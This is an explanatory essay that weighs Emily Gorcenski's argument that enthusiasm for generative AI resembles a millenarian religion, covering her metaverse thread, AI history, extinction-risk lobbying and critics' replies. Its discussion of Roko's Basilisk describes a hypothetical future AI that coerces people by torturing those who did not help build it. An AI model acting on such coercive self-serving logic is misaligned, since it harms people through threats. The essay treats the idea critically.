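# Emily Gorcenski's critique of generative AI and large language model hype

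## Who is Emily Gorcenski, and what has she said about generative AI?

Emily Gorcenski is an American data scientist and activist who has written critically about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content from patterns in their training data. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. Gorcenski's essay *Making God*, which she posted on her website on 25 November 2023, argues that enthusiasm for AI has taken the form of a religious movement and that it serves the people who promote it. The essay grew out of her earlier writing about the metaverse, and she wrote it around the time she was advising companies on how to use generative AI.

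### Career and activism

Gorcenski entered Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 2000 and earned a degree in mathematics. By her own account, she began working in 2008 with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting internal weights. Every LLM is a neural network, but in 2008, Gorcenski recalls, they were niche tools for specific technical problems. People did not use them in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. After 2012, neural networks became very good at recognising images, and companies started hiring academics as "data scientists" on very high salaries. She became one of them.

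She went on to lead data and AI work at the German arm of Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. Her Women in Data & AI speaker biography, *Emily Gorcenski*, lists her title as Head of Data & AI and mentions projects in spaceflight, retail and medical devices. Her career building data systems for businesses gives her a good view of how the industry sells itself to customers. She has less of an advantage over other informed observers in predicting what the largest models will be able to do, since nothing in her public biographies suggests that she has worked on building them.

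The other half of her public work concerns the far right. In August 2017 she counter-protested at the Unite the Right rally, a gathering of white nationalists in Charlottesville, Virginia. Afterwards she created First Vigil, a website that used court documents and other public records to follow the trials of white nationalists. She also lists on her site a study of the daily lives of violent far-right actors, again drawn from court records. She sits on the advisory board of a research project that tracks how the authorities prosecute extremism and political violence.

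Much of "Making God" concerns this history rather than language models. Its middle part discusses Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote anti-egalitarian political theory under the name Mencius Moldbug, and the row that followed when LambdaConf, a programming conference, invited him to speak in 2016. Gorcenski says that her opposition put her on a list of "social justice warriors", and she counts that opposition among her first acts of public antifascism. She also holds that the alt-right learned to manipulate social media algorithms before its opponents understood what was happening. Her dealings with that movement in person probably explain why she treats AI as a political matter from the start.

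### The metaverse as a digital heaven

Gorcenski's argument about AI began with Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, a persistent virtual world in which people would work, play and meet. In 2021 he renamed Facebook's parent company Meta and committed it to building this world. About a year later, Gorcenski posted a Twitter thread about his motives, which Harrison Dupré quoted at length in *Interesting Theory*, an article for the technology news site Futurism. She claimed that rich technologists sincerely expect to upload their minds to computers before they die, and are building the metaverse as a place for those minds to live. "You know who builds heavens?" she wrote. "Gods." She added that such a heaven could give better rewards to people who had contributed more data and effort to it, giving believers a reason to do all they could for it now.

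Harrison Dupré thought the theory less outlandish than it sounds, noting that other technology billionaires have put money into living longer. She also conceded that it was "a bit of psychoanalysis", which seems right. The parts of the thread that Futurism quoted don't include Zuckerberg saying he wants any of this.

Gorcenski made the longer version of the case in *Zuckerberg's Basilisk*, published on her site on 30 October 2022. Meta was spending about $15 billion a year on the metaverse, while Zoom, the video-meeting company it would supposedly be competing with, had a total market value of about $25 billion. She saw no consumer demand for meetings in virtual reality and no serious prospect in education either. She thought the commercial case could not explain the spending, and she found an explanation in the Singularity, a predicted point at which technological progress becomes so fast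 that it changes human life beyond recognition. Many people who expect the Singularity also expect it to bring superintelligent AI and a way of copying human minds into machines.

She connects this belief with two movements that come up throughout her later writing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism, which has many adherents among effective altruists, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. In Gorcenski's reading, the trillions of future people in longtermist arguments almost certainly have to be digital people, spread across the galaxy, so anyone who takes those numbers seriously has a motive to make digital life possible. (Her later gloss on effective altruism is harsher. In "Making God" she reduces it to the idea that even fraudulent profit is justifiable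 if it pays for charity, which few effective altruists would accept as a description of their view.)

The weak step in Gorcenski's argument is the one from the budget to the afterlife. Companies often spend heavily on products that nobody turns out to want, and Meta had an ordinary business reason to want its own platform, since it reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software. The mismatch Gorcenski noticed was real, but it shows at most that the investment was a poor one, not why Zuckerberg made it.

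The essay's title refers to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. According to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, the argument was that a sufficiently powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but not helped create it. Most of the forum's commenters rejected this, arguing that the AI, once it existed, would gain nothing by punishing people for decisions they had already made. Gorcenski replaces the single all-powerful AI with the many algorithms that would run the metaverse and reconstruct each person from data. In her version, people who had handed over plenty of data would live on as detailed, convincing copies. People who had refused would survive as crude copies, built from whatever the company had gathered about them anyway, and their families would be talking to a husk.

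This version partly avoids the objection that the LessWrong commenters raised, though Gorcenski does not make the point herself. Her algorithms need not use any resources to carry out a threat, because the punishment is just what a model looks like when it has too little information. The scenario still requires mind-copying to work and the metaverse to succeed, and she grants both only for the sake of the exercise. She says she does not think the outcome is likely, calls the underlying belief "dorm room philosophy", and doubts that general AI is ever possible. But she wants the reader to take the believers seriously. If people with billions of dollars act on a prediction, it has effects whether or not it is true. "Making God" applies the same reasoning to AI a year later.

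### Advice to companies

Between the two essays, Gorcenski spoke and wrote about AI in a quite different tone. *The Realities of Working in Data with Emily Gorcenski*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud released on 7 March 2023, covered the usefulness of big data, the ethics of AI and how people get into the profession. *GenAI practical governance*, an article she wrote for the website of her employer, Thoughtworks, is more substantial. It is undated but mentions a leaked Google memo that became public in May 2023, so she finished it in that month or later.

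Gorcenski opens the article by crediting LLMs with "immense potential" for business, then describes two kinds of security risk. The first is leaked data. If an employee pastes confidential code or customer data into a chatbot and the provider trains on it, the information may surface in another user's answer. The second is bad code. LLMs learn from obsolete and insecure programs as well as good ones, and in her view they cannot reason about which is which. She cites a study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which 40% of 1,689 generated programs contained potential vulnerabilities. She suggests that companies buy access on terms that forbid training on their data, route every request through an internal service that strips out personal details, or run a smaller model on their own machines. Above all, she says, they should test generated code automatically and have people review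 it.

In the Thoughtworks article, Gorcenski wrote that AI coding tools worked best for her when she already knew what a good result looked like, and that the hours she had to spend looking for odd cases and unexpected behaviour cancelled some of the gain. She expected the strongest software teams to benefit most, because they already had thorough tests and could quickly undo a bad release. Weak teams might gain nothing, and in the worst cases might do more damage with AI than without it. She claimed that the time saved depends on how good the surrounding engineering is, but she offered this as a practitioner's judgement, without measurements of her own.

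Her second contribution of this kind was a video briefing for WIRED's British edition, made with a Thoughtworks colleague and titled "Drive Impact, Not Hype: What Business Leaders Must Know About GenAI". Gorcenski lists it on her site, without a date, as a conversation about generative AI in large companies. The title alone separates her from critics who think businesses should avoid the technology.

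### *Making God*

She posted the essay within days of Sam Altman's return as chief executive of OpenAI, whose board had dismissed him the week before, and its closing pages discuss that episode. The first of its three parts, "Θεογονία" (theogony, the birth of the gods), runs from medieval monasteries and American westward expansion to the failures of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s. "Resurrection" moves from the revival of neural networks in 2012 to the 2016 election, the alt-right and the cryptocurrency boom. "Apotheosis" covers ChatGPT and what followed. Gorcenski argues throughout that high technology has "all the hallmarks of a millenarian cult", millenarianism being the belief in a coming total transformation of the world, usually with salvation for believers. In her view, cryptocurrency, the metaverse and generative AI are parts of one project to build a digital afterlife, and generative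 AI is the first of them that ordinary people have found a use for. She adds that talk of human extinction distracts regulators from nearer harms such as unemployment, and that the movement suits the American evangelical far right, whether or not the technologists intend it.

Gorcenski presents herself as an insider. She writes that she went into data science "chasing money and status" and has earned a few million dollars from it over her lifetime, not all of it "out of pure goodwill". She sums this up as "I'm also not innocent". She had spoken about the ethics of technology over the years but had mostly retired from that by the time she wrote the essay. She also says she believes data science has plenty of good uses, including humanitarian ones. These disclosures make it harder to dismiss her as someone who dislikes computers. They also show that her income came from the trade she was criticising,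 and the Thoughtworks article ends with an invitation to discover the firm's generative AI services. Little can be inferred from this either way, because a consultancy can profit from caution as easily as from enthusiasm, and she published the essay on her own site.

### How the essay circulated

Gorcenski did not expect to win over people inside the industry. Near the end of the essay, she predicts that it will go down badly on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, if any of its regulars read that far. The essay has had little traceable response. (Roughly) Daily's *Even a fool who keeps silent is considered wise*, a blog post whose date is inferred from its reference to the anniversary of Ada Lovelace's death on 27 November, reprinted a long excerpt, called the essay "substantial– and important" and recommended reading all of it. It also recommended related pieces by Molly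 White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, and the linguist Emily Bender. The excerpt keeps the missionaries, the doomsday cults and one passage on the evangelical right but omits Yarvin, the alt-right and the 2016 conference row, so readers who found the essay there saw the religious comparison without most of the politics. Her shorter, funnier thread on Zuckerberg reached a larger outlet, Futurism.

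Few people have published replies to Gorcenski, which makes her critique hard to assess. She acknowledges that she was not the first to compare AI with religion, and says the journalist Sigal Samuel did so a few months earlier and in far fewer words. Objections to the comparison are therefore easier to find in replies to other writers than to her.

Gorcenski does not appear to have returned to the subject. *Emily F. Gorcenski*, a blog catalogue entry on ooh.directory, counts nine posts on her site in November 2023 and only one in July 2024, when its figures end. The most recent posts it lists are two travel pieces and a review of a Max Beerbohm novel. Gorcenski's own page of her work on generative AI lists only the security article and the WIRED briefing. That page is incomplete, since it omits "Making God", but she has made no traceable statement about the models and coding agents of 2025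 and 2026. She rebuilt the website in August 2026, and the essay's date stamp still gives 25 November 2023 as its last update.

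## Why does she compare AI enthusiasm to a religion?

Gorcenski's case is mostly historical. She argues that Americans came to see the mastery of nature as a duty God had given them, and that creating life was the last thing left to master. When attempts to create life failed, the people behind them promised something bigger. In her account, the expectation that a superintelligent machine will soon save or destroy humanity is an old religious hope expressed in technical language.

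### From Niagara Falls to artificial gods

Gorcenski draws on two historians. David Noble wrote in *The Religion of Technology* that early Christian thinkers saw no link between technology and getting closer to God. That changed around twelve hundred years ago, when monks began to treat command over nature as God's will. David Nye studied the awe that Americans felt before Niagara Falls and later before railways and skyscrapers. Gorcenski connects the two accounts through Manifest Destiny, the doctrine that God had chosen the United States to spread across the continent. Technology made the conquest possible, and the doctrine excused the atrocities committed during it.

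By the mid-twentieth century, engineers had learned to fly and split the atom. Gorcenski writes that one question remained: "could man create life?" The mathematician John von Neumann had begun to study cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, as a possible basis for machines that copy themselves. The American military, fearing the next war, paid for early AI research.

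In the early 1970s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a speech-understanding programme that, in Gorcenski's account, missed its goals after five years. In 1973 the British government released a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers had promised. Funding and interest then collapsed in what is known as an "AI winter". Gorcenski blames a second winter on Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme whose aims included letting people talk to computers in ordinary language.

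Gorcenski is most interested in how believers responded. In the 1980s, she says, they moved from artificial intelligence to a more ambitious goal, artificial life. The writer Rudy Rucker predicted in 1989 that many people then living would see live robots on the moon, and said it was mankind's manifest destiny to "pass the torch of life and intelligence on to the computer". In the 1990s Earl Cox, an expert in fuzzy logic, expected people to download their minds into machines and explore the universe. Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*, which by her summary predicts that humanity will merge into a universe-spanning collective by the 2040s. Now the goal is superintelligence, or as she puts it, "making artificial gods". She compares this with doomsday cults, which double down when a prophecy fails.

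The quotations are her best evidence, and people in the industry have since supplied more. Labowe-Stoll reports in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* that OpenAI's Sam Altman told developers in London in 2024 that working on advanced AI felt like "being on the side of the angels". According to the newsletter Creative Good, a founder of A.G.I. House, a mansion near San Francisco that hosts AI gatherings, told a reporter in 2026 that AI was "something analogous to the Second Coming". Some of this is surely showmanship, but people in the industry do use religious language themselves.

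Her sequence is less convincing. She credits von Neumann with an early version of the Singularity hypothesis, but he died in 1957, before any of the failures on her list. By her own dates, the grandest ambition came first, so disappointment can't have produced it. The later change was in how many people took it seriously and how much money they had.

### The record of failure

Gorcenski is right that AI researchers have a terrible record as forecasters. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicting in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". Haigh thinks the founders consistently and spectacularly overestimated their methods.

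He disagrees about the 1970s, though. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. American funding did tighten, but partly because Congress in 1973 barred the Pentagon's agency from paying for research without a direct military use. Meanwhile, the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, which suggests the field had not collapsed. Gorcenski could reply that a movement that nearly triples in size after a damning report is rather like the one she describes.

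She also misdates a failure that she uses as evidence. She says that Lisp machines, computers built to run the main AI programming language efficiently, failed in the first AI winter, and that their failure disproved the excuse that AI only lacked computing power. But these machines were products of the 1980s boom, as Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, and their market collapsed with it at the end of the decade. The excuse also turned out to be partly right. By Gorcenski's own account, neural networks revived around 2012 because researchers started running them on graphics chips, which were far better suited to the calculations.

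She credits IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, with developing the convolutional neural networks behind that revival. These networks, which scan an image for the same small patterns at every position, predate the laboratory's work. Kunihiko Fukushima described a forerunner in 1980, and Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs was training them to read handwritten digits by 1989. IDSIA's achievement was to make them fast enough to win competitions. The idea had been around for more than twenty years before better hardware and more data allowed it to revive the field.

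Most of the failures on her list came from a different method, symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for the computer to follow. It was the mainstream approach from the 1960s to the 1980s. A leading textbook of 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences, according to the Communications of the ACM column, and the people who kept working on them called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. The long run of failed rule-based systems is a good reason to distrust any AI researcher who names a date, but a much weaker reason to expect networks trained on huge amounts of data to fail too. Gorcenski partly concedes that the pattern broke when she says the image systems beat the human benchmark and calls ChatGPT a "step change". She never explains why the pattern should resume, and AI's results since 2023 have made that harder to argue.

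A late prediction can still come true. Haigh points out in the first Communications of the ACM column that forecasters of the same era were also too optimistic about computer graphics and databases, but that both technologies eventually surpassed the predictions. Progress with language models, however, does little to show that anyone can copy a brain, so Cox's and Kurzweil's hopes of immortality through mind uploading remain about as speculative as Gorcenski says.

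AI researchers also did not always double down. In 1984, at the height of the boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott told the field's main conference of a "deep unease" that inflated expectations would end in disaster. The worst case he described, which he called unlikely, was much like the collapse that followed. Terry Winograd, whose program for discussing toy blocks in English had been a showpiece of the 1970s, later said that its famous dialogue had been carefully scripted, and he left AI research. Even the Lighthill Report passage that Gorcenski quotes criticises publicised claims for going further than most researchers' own expectations. Many researchers could admit they were wrong, so Gorcenski's description fits the promoters better.

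### A digital afterlife

Religions usually offer something after death, and Gorcenski sees a similar offer in four technologies she calls the "web3 quadrilogy" (web3 is the cryptocurrency industry's name for an internet built on blockchains). The metaverse, as in her earlier thread about Zuckerberg, is where the dead will live. Cryptocurrency gives them an economy "detached from material production", and non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records that mark someone as the owner of a digital item, give them scarcity and property. Generative AI supplies the minds. She says any one of these might be a passing fashion, but together they are the foundations of the Singularity.

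The four parts do fit together, but they would fit an online game just as well, since a game also needs a world, a currency, things to own and characters to meet. Gorcenski doesn't quote anyone involved describing the four as a single project, and different people built them for different reasons. She mentions, for example, that some cryptocurrency enthusiasts wanted money that governments couldn't control.

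Her account of what happened next is also hard to reconcile with a shared faith. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Social media promoters dropped their crypto labels and presented themselves as language-model experts, and Zuckerberg laid off thousands of people he had hired for the metaverse. People who thought they were building heaven would presumably not have abandoned crypto and the metaverse so quickly, and these people behaved as if they were looking for the next thing to sell. Zuckerberg has since mocked the faith she attributes to him, saying that people in the industry talk about building "this one true AI" almost as if they were "creating God or something", as quoted in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*.

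Some influential people, such as Kurzweil, do want to live forever through technology. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, lists immortality among the hopes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. Gorcenski shows that this wish exists, but not that it explains where the industry's money went.

She is more convincing on recruitment. Technology companies employ people with the job title "evangelist", and a cryptocurrency scheme, like a missionary church, depends on new converts. But she also says that generative AI succeeded where the other three failed because it had ordinary uses, and a person can ask a chatbot to tidy up a letter without believing in anything. If AI products sell to people with no interest in the Singularity, the religious comparison can describe some of the people who make them, but it explains little about the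 customers.

### Two tests for a cult

After a frustrating exchange with some AI enthusiasts, Gorcenski texted a friend, the activist Eve Ettinger, who had escaped an evangelical Christian cult. She asked whether there were any tests for being in a cult. Ettinger gave her two questions to ask, which were whether you can raise forbidden questions without the group ostracising you, and whether the group can replace its leader or would collapse.

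Gorcenski's comparison rests partly on how critics of AI have been treated. Google had pushed out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, Microsoft and Facebook had dismissed teams working on responsible AI, and people who still spoke up faced organised harassment online. This is evidence that dissenters could be punished, but some insiders question the enthusiasm without being punished. According to Christianity Today, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written that much of the excitement about AGI may be "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture", which is close to Gorcenski's own thesis.

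Her own essay contains a stronger example for this test, Roko's Basilisk, the vengeful future AI, but she mentions it only to call it "a repackaged Antichrist mythology". According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for several years. Ettinger surely meant cases like this, where a founder forbids a topic because just hearing about it might be dangerous.

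The rest of the story is less helpful to Gorcenski. Yudkowsky, like most commenters, thought Roko's argument was wrong. He says he imposed the ban because he considered it irresponsible to spread any idea that might harm people who heard it. The ban stopped members from publicly explaining why they disagreed, and outsiders concluded that the forum believed in the basilisk. This is LessWrong's own account, but it includes some awkward details, such as a report that the idea gave one person terrible nightmares. It shows that a few people were frightened, not that the forum shared a doctrine. "Antichrist" is also the wrong comparison. Roko's AI was meant to be benevolent, so it is more like a God who sends people to hell, and Roko offered its cruelty as a reason not to build it.

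When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of the staff threatened to quit, and he returned within five days with more power than before. Gorcenski takes this as a failure of the second test, but employees had practical reasons to act as they did. Many owned a stake in OpenAI that would have lost much of its value if the company had broken up, and Microsoft had already offered Altman a job, so they had somewhere to follow him. Plenty of firms with a famous founder would fail the same test. The episode also involved only one company, whereas her conclusion is about "high technology" in general, which would have carried on at Google and elsewhere whatever happened to Altman.

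### The political argument

Gorcenski thinks Sigal Samuel's earlier Vox article perhaps left out some of the politics, and she wanted to add that part herself.

She starts with Nathan Rotenstreich, an Israeli philosopher who wrote in the early 1970s that "the authoritarian drive in man has become the technological drive". He meant that people build technology to control nature and one another. Gorcenski reasons that, if so, creating artificial life would be the ultimate expression of that drive. She acknowledges that Rotenstreich was writing about television. His claim covers all technology and would count against vaccines as much as against AI, so it can't show that AI has a special link with authoritarian politics.

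Gorcenski links AI to fascism through Curtis Yarvin, whose blog helped found neoreaction, a movement that favours rule by an elite or even a monarch. Yarvin was prominent in functional programming, a coding style that prizes purity and abstraction, and she thinks his taste for purity carried over into his politics. She adds that Lisp, the main AI language of the 1960s and 1970s, is also broadly functional, and concludes that AI "has been catnip for fascists ever since its earliest days", though she names no fascist from that period. John McCarthy, Lisp's inventor, had a communist upbringing and visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s, according to the first Communications of the ACM column, though his politics later moved to the right.

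Her best political evidence is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, published a month before her essay. She had good reason to find it alarming. Andreessen names several dozen "patron saints", including Nick Land, a philosopher closely associated with neoreaction, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who co-wrote the Fascist manifesto of 1919. He also adapts a passage of Marinetti's about beauty, struggle and violent assault, attributing it only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". He lists "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" among the ideas he considers hostile.

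Parts of the manifesto also don't fit her reading. Andreessen names authoritarianism as an enemy, says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and holds that technology is indifferent to race, religion and sexuality. Gorcenski sums up his philosophy by changing one word of a fourteen-word white supremacist slogan, then invites readers to look at pictures of the thinkers he lists and ask who "our" children are. The slogan is her addition, and she could have made her point with Marinetti alone. The people on his list are mostly white and male, but they also include Thomas Sowell, Dambisa Moyo and Calestous Juma.

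A bigger problem is that Gorcenski groups together people who oppose each other. She treats effective altruism, longtermism, techno-optimism, neoreaction and fascism as "variations on a savior mythology", in which a group is both the victim of a threat and the only one able to defeat it. Yet Andreessen, whom she accuses of cultish thinking, puts "existential risk", a central concern of longtermists, first on his list of hostile ideas. Earlier in 2023 he had said that people who fear AI catastrophe belong to "apocalypse cults", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

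Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the philosopher Émile Torres argues AI's "doomers" and "accelerationists" are in a "clash of eschatologies" within one futuristic faith. Rival sects can hate each other, so the hostility between the two camps doesn't rule out a shared religion. But the term "savior mythology" is loose enough to cover most political movements, including Gorcenski's own antifascism, since antifascists also warn of a threat and ask people to join them in stopping it.

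Near the end, Gorcenski says she doesn't mean "to simply call everything I don't like fascist", and notes that Altman is gay and Jewish and was furious at Donald Trump's election in 2016. She claims that the cultishness of high technology "meshes perfectly" with the American evangelical far right, and that technologists are being used. Her main example is Trump's 2016 campaign, which targeted voters with harvested Facebook data and drew its most fervent support from evangelicals, some of whom expected him to hasten the end times. In this example, a political movement used tools that technologists had built, and those tools would have worked equally well if none of their builders had believed in the Singularity.

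The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) connects AI enthusiasm to far-right ideas with less reliance on guilt by association. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He wanted science to guide people on government and sex, as religion had done. The essay argues that this kind of secular religion still links eugenics to today's promoters of AI. Someone can inherit that attitude without having read Yarvin, so this connection fits people like Altman better.

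### Does the resemblance show that the belief is false?

Scholars of religion made the comparison well before ChatGPT. Robert Geraci wrote about "apocalyptic AI" in 2008. In a quote published by Value the Markets, he suggests that the technology appeals to people in Silicon Valley who have set aside "ordinary approaches to transcendence and meaning". Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) excerpts an article by Samuel, who points to the same hopes of uploaded minds and eternal life that Gorcenski does, and to a future that holds either salvation or doom. Sociologists have been slower to see the resemblance. The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) calls Silicon Valley's techno-religion counterintuitive because it clashes with sociologists' assumptions about religion and technology.

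All this may explain why people believe in the Singularity, but it can't settle whether they're wrong. The Social Science Research Council has published a list of the stages of an apocalypse story, from prophecy through tribulation to a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, such as the approach of an asteroid. An astronomer who warned of a real asteroid would fit this pattern too, and the only way to check the warning would be to look at the sky. Gorcenski's own history supports the same point, since she ends with technologies that Americans once regarded with religious awe and that all worked: the locomotive, the skyscraper, the atom bomb and the Saturn V rocket.

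The comparison can still affect how much to trust a believer's word. If someone would expect a machine god whatever the evidence, you can learn very little from their confidence, and it makes sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on them. The comparison also points to a danger in how believers might behave, whether or not superintelligence arrives. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, warns in Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley’s vision for AI?* that treating something as sacred "can enable harm".

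The fullest reply from the people Gorcenski describes is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which responds to Torres and Gebru, who coined the label TESCREAL for a bundle of beliefs that includes transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism. Brennan grants that these groups share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will get very odd very soon, but objects to treating everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and Brennan is "all for religion" if the word covers any community that works together for a better world.

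Brennan's more important point is that the real disagreement is factual. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years worry about it, people who don't think so worry more about something else, and philosophy has little to do with it. Brennan probably understates how much philosophy affects which arguments people find plausible. But Gorcenski can't settle the factual question with history. Her dismissal of extinction risk as a distraction depends on her claim that "we are not close to the creation of an Artificial General Intelligence", and she gives no evidence for that claim apart from the old failures.

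## Who does she think gains from overstated claims about AI?

Gorcenski thinks the people selling AI profit from their frequent talk of it wiping out humanity, which she considers unlikely. In her account, promoters need a grand future to sell, and executives would rather talk to regulators about human extinction than about unemployment. She thinks effective altruism then lets rich people feel virtuous about all of this.

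### From crypto to AI

Gorcenski argues that successful evangelism needs a promised land and a "willing mark" who is desperate to get there, preferably one who will recruit others. Cryptocurrency had both for a while, because each buyer's profits depended on later buyers. But the Singularity is "really only attractive to nerds", and most people had no use for the metaverse. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX barely affected the wider economy. ChatGPT, released soon afterwards, had what she calls "commercial viability and real-world relevance", and companies and promoters moved to AI.

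Investors did move from web3 to AI. In March 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that early-stage venture capitalists increasingly preferred web3 start-ups to AI ones. Web3 start-ups raised $26.6 billion that year but under $7 billion in 2023, a drop of 74%, according to Crunchbase figures reported in PPC Land. AI companies raised $124.3 billion in 2024.

Workers moved much less. Garcia (2025), in *Crypto lost 1,000 jobs to AI since ChatGPT launched*, reports that about 1,000 people left crypto for AI start-ups and that the same number joined crypto from other industries. The figures come from Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, which has raised billions of dollars for crypto and so has a strong reason to call the industry healthy.

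Crypto also recovered, and its total market value had passed $4 trillion by October 2025. PYMNTS's *Crypto Stocks Suffer as Investors Send AI Soaring* describes investors again selling bitcoin to buy AI by August 2026, which suggests they were following returns.

Gorcenski's economic argument holds even if nobody involved believes in the Singularity, and other critics describe similar incentives without the religious element. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, argue that investors and manufacturers call a technology inevitable so that customers will build it into their systems early. Removing it later is difficult, so they can profit from the hype even if the product disappoints. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that researchers also benefit, because their funders expect quick results and reward exaggeration.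 The Chinese company Baidu, for example, cheated on a well-known image-recognition test and used the results in its marketing.

### Extinction risk as "arbitrage"

Gorcenski says that "Singularity theorists" use fear in a way that resembles arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference in price between two markets. They tell regulators that superintelligent AI would be terribly dangerous and offer to support rules against it, while telling everyone else that it will arrive soon. She thinks such AI is a long way off, so they give up almost nothing by making the offer. Meanwhile, she says, regulators neglect mass unemployment, harm to education, misinformation and "encoded social injustice" (discrimination built into automated systems), where rules would cost AI companies money.

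Many people made this complaint in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to some of them, quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gorcenski goes further and claims the distraction is deliberate. She also says the public's fears are "largely misguided", because people worry more about extinction than about inequality.

She seems to be wrong about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various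 outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants and used all three measures, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, and in the first experiment it slightly increased it. In the second experiment, however, these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051). The third experiment did not reproduce the drop.

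These results are weaker evidence about regulators. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a legislature has limited time, and five headlines are very different from years of lobbying. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings of extinction would therefore be a poor way for companies to distract voters.

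*Ask Me Anything*, Bareis's (2026) study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, notes that in 2023 the president of the European Commission quoted a public statement about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis thinks such talk pushed aside questions about who controls the models and the data. But the European Union adopted its AI Act the following year, and much of that law deals with present uses such as hiring, credit and policing. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from immediate problems.

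If Gorcenski is right, companies should accept rules about catastrophe because those rules don't burden them. One test is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing and made AI developers liable for catastrophic harms. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft it. Large technology companies lobbied against it, which suggests they expected it to burden them, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Gorcenski could answer that she only accused companies of promising to support regulation, and OpenAI fits that description well. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and his company opposed SB 1047 fifteen months later. But that answer implies that rules about extinction can burden companies, and that the people asking for them weren't simply doing the industry a favour.

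Some of those people have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, supported SB 1047. Gorcenski's category of "Singularity theorists" leaves out people who believe the warnings and want to restrain the companies. Such warnings can still help sales, since a Nobel laureate who fears a technology is also vouching for its power, but that side effect is not evidence of his motives.

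Anthropic is a harder case because it has something to sell. In September 2023 it promised in a published policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A sceptic could call this advertising, since the promise made the company's future models sound powerful and required nothing of it at the time. In May 2025, however, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Gorcenski expected companies to choose safety commitments that didn't affect their daily business. This commitment affected a product on sale, though customers with no interest in such weapons would rarely have noticed.

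### The treatment of ethicists

Gorcenski says the main obstacle to generative AI was a "relatively small and disempowered group" of technology ethicists, many of them women and people of colour, and that companies got rid of them. Her examples from Google, Microsoft and Facebook are real, but she simplifies them.

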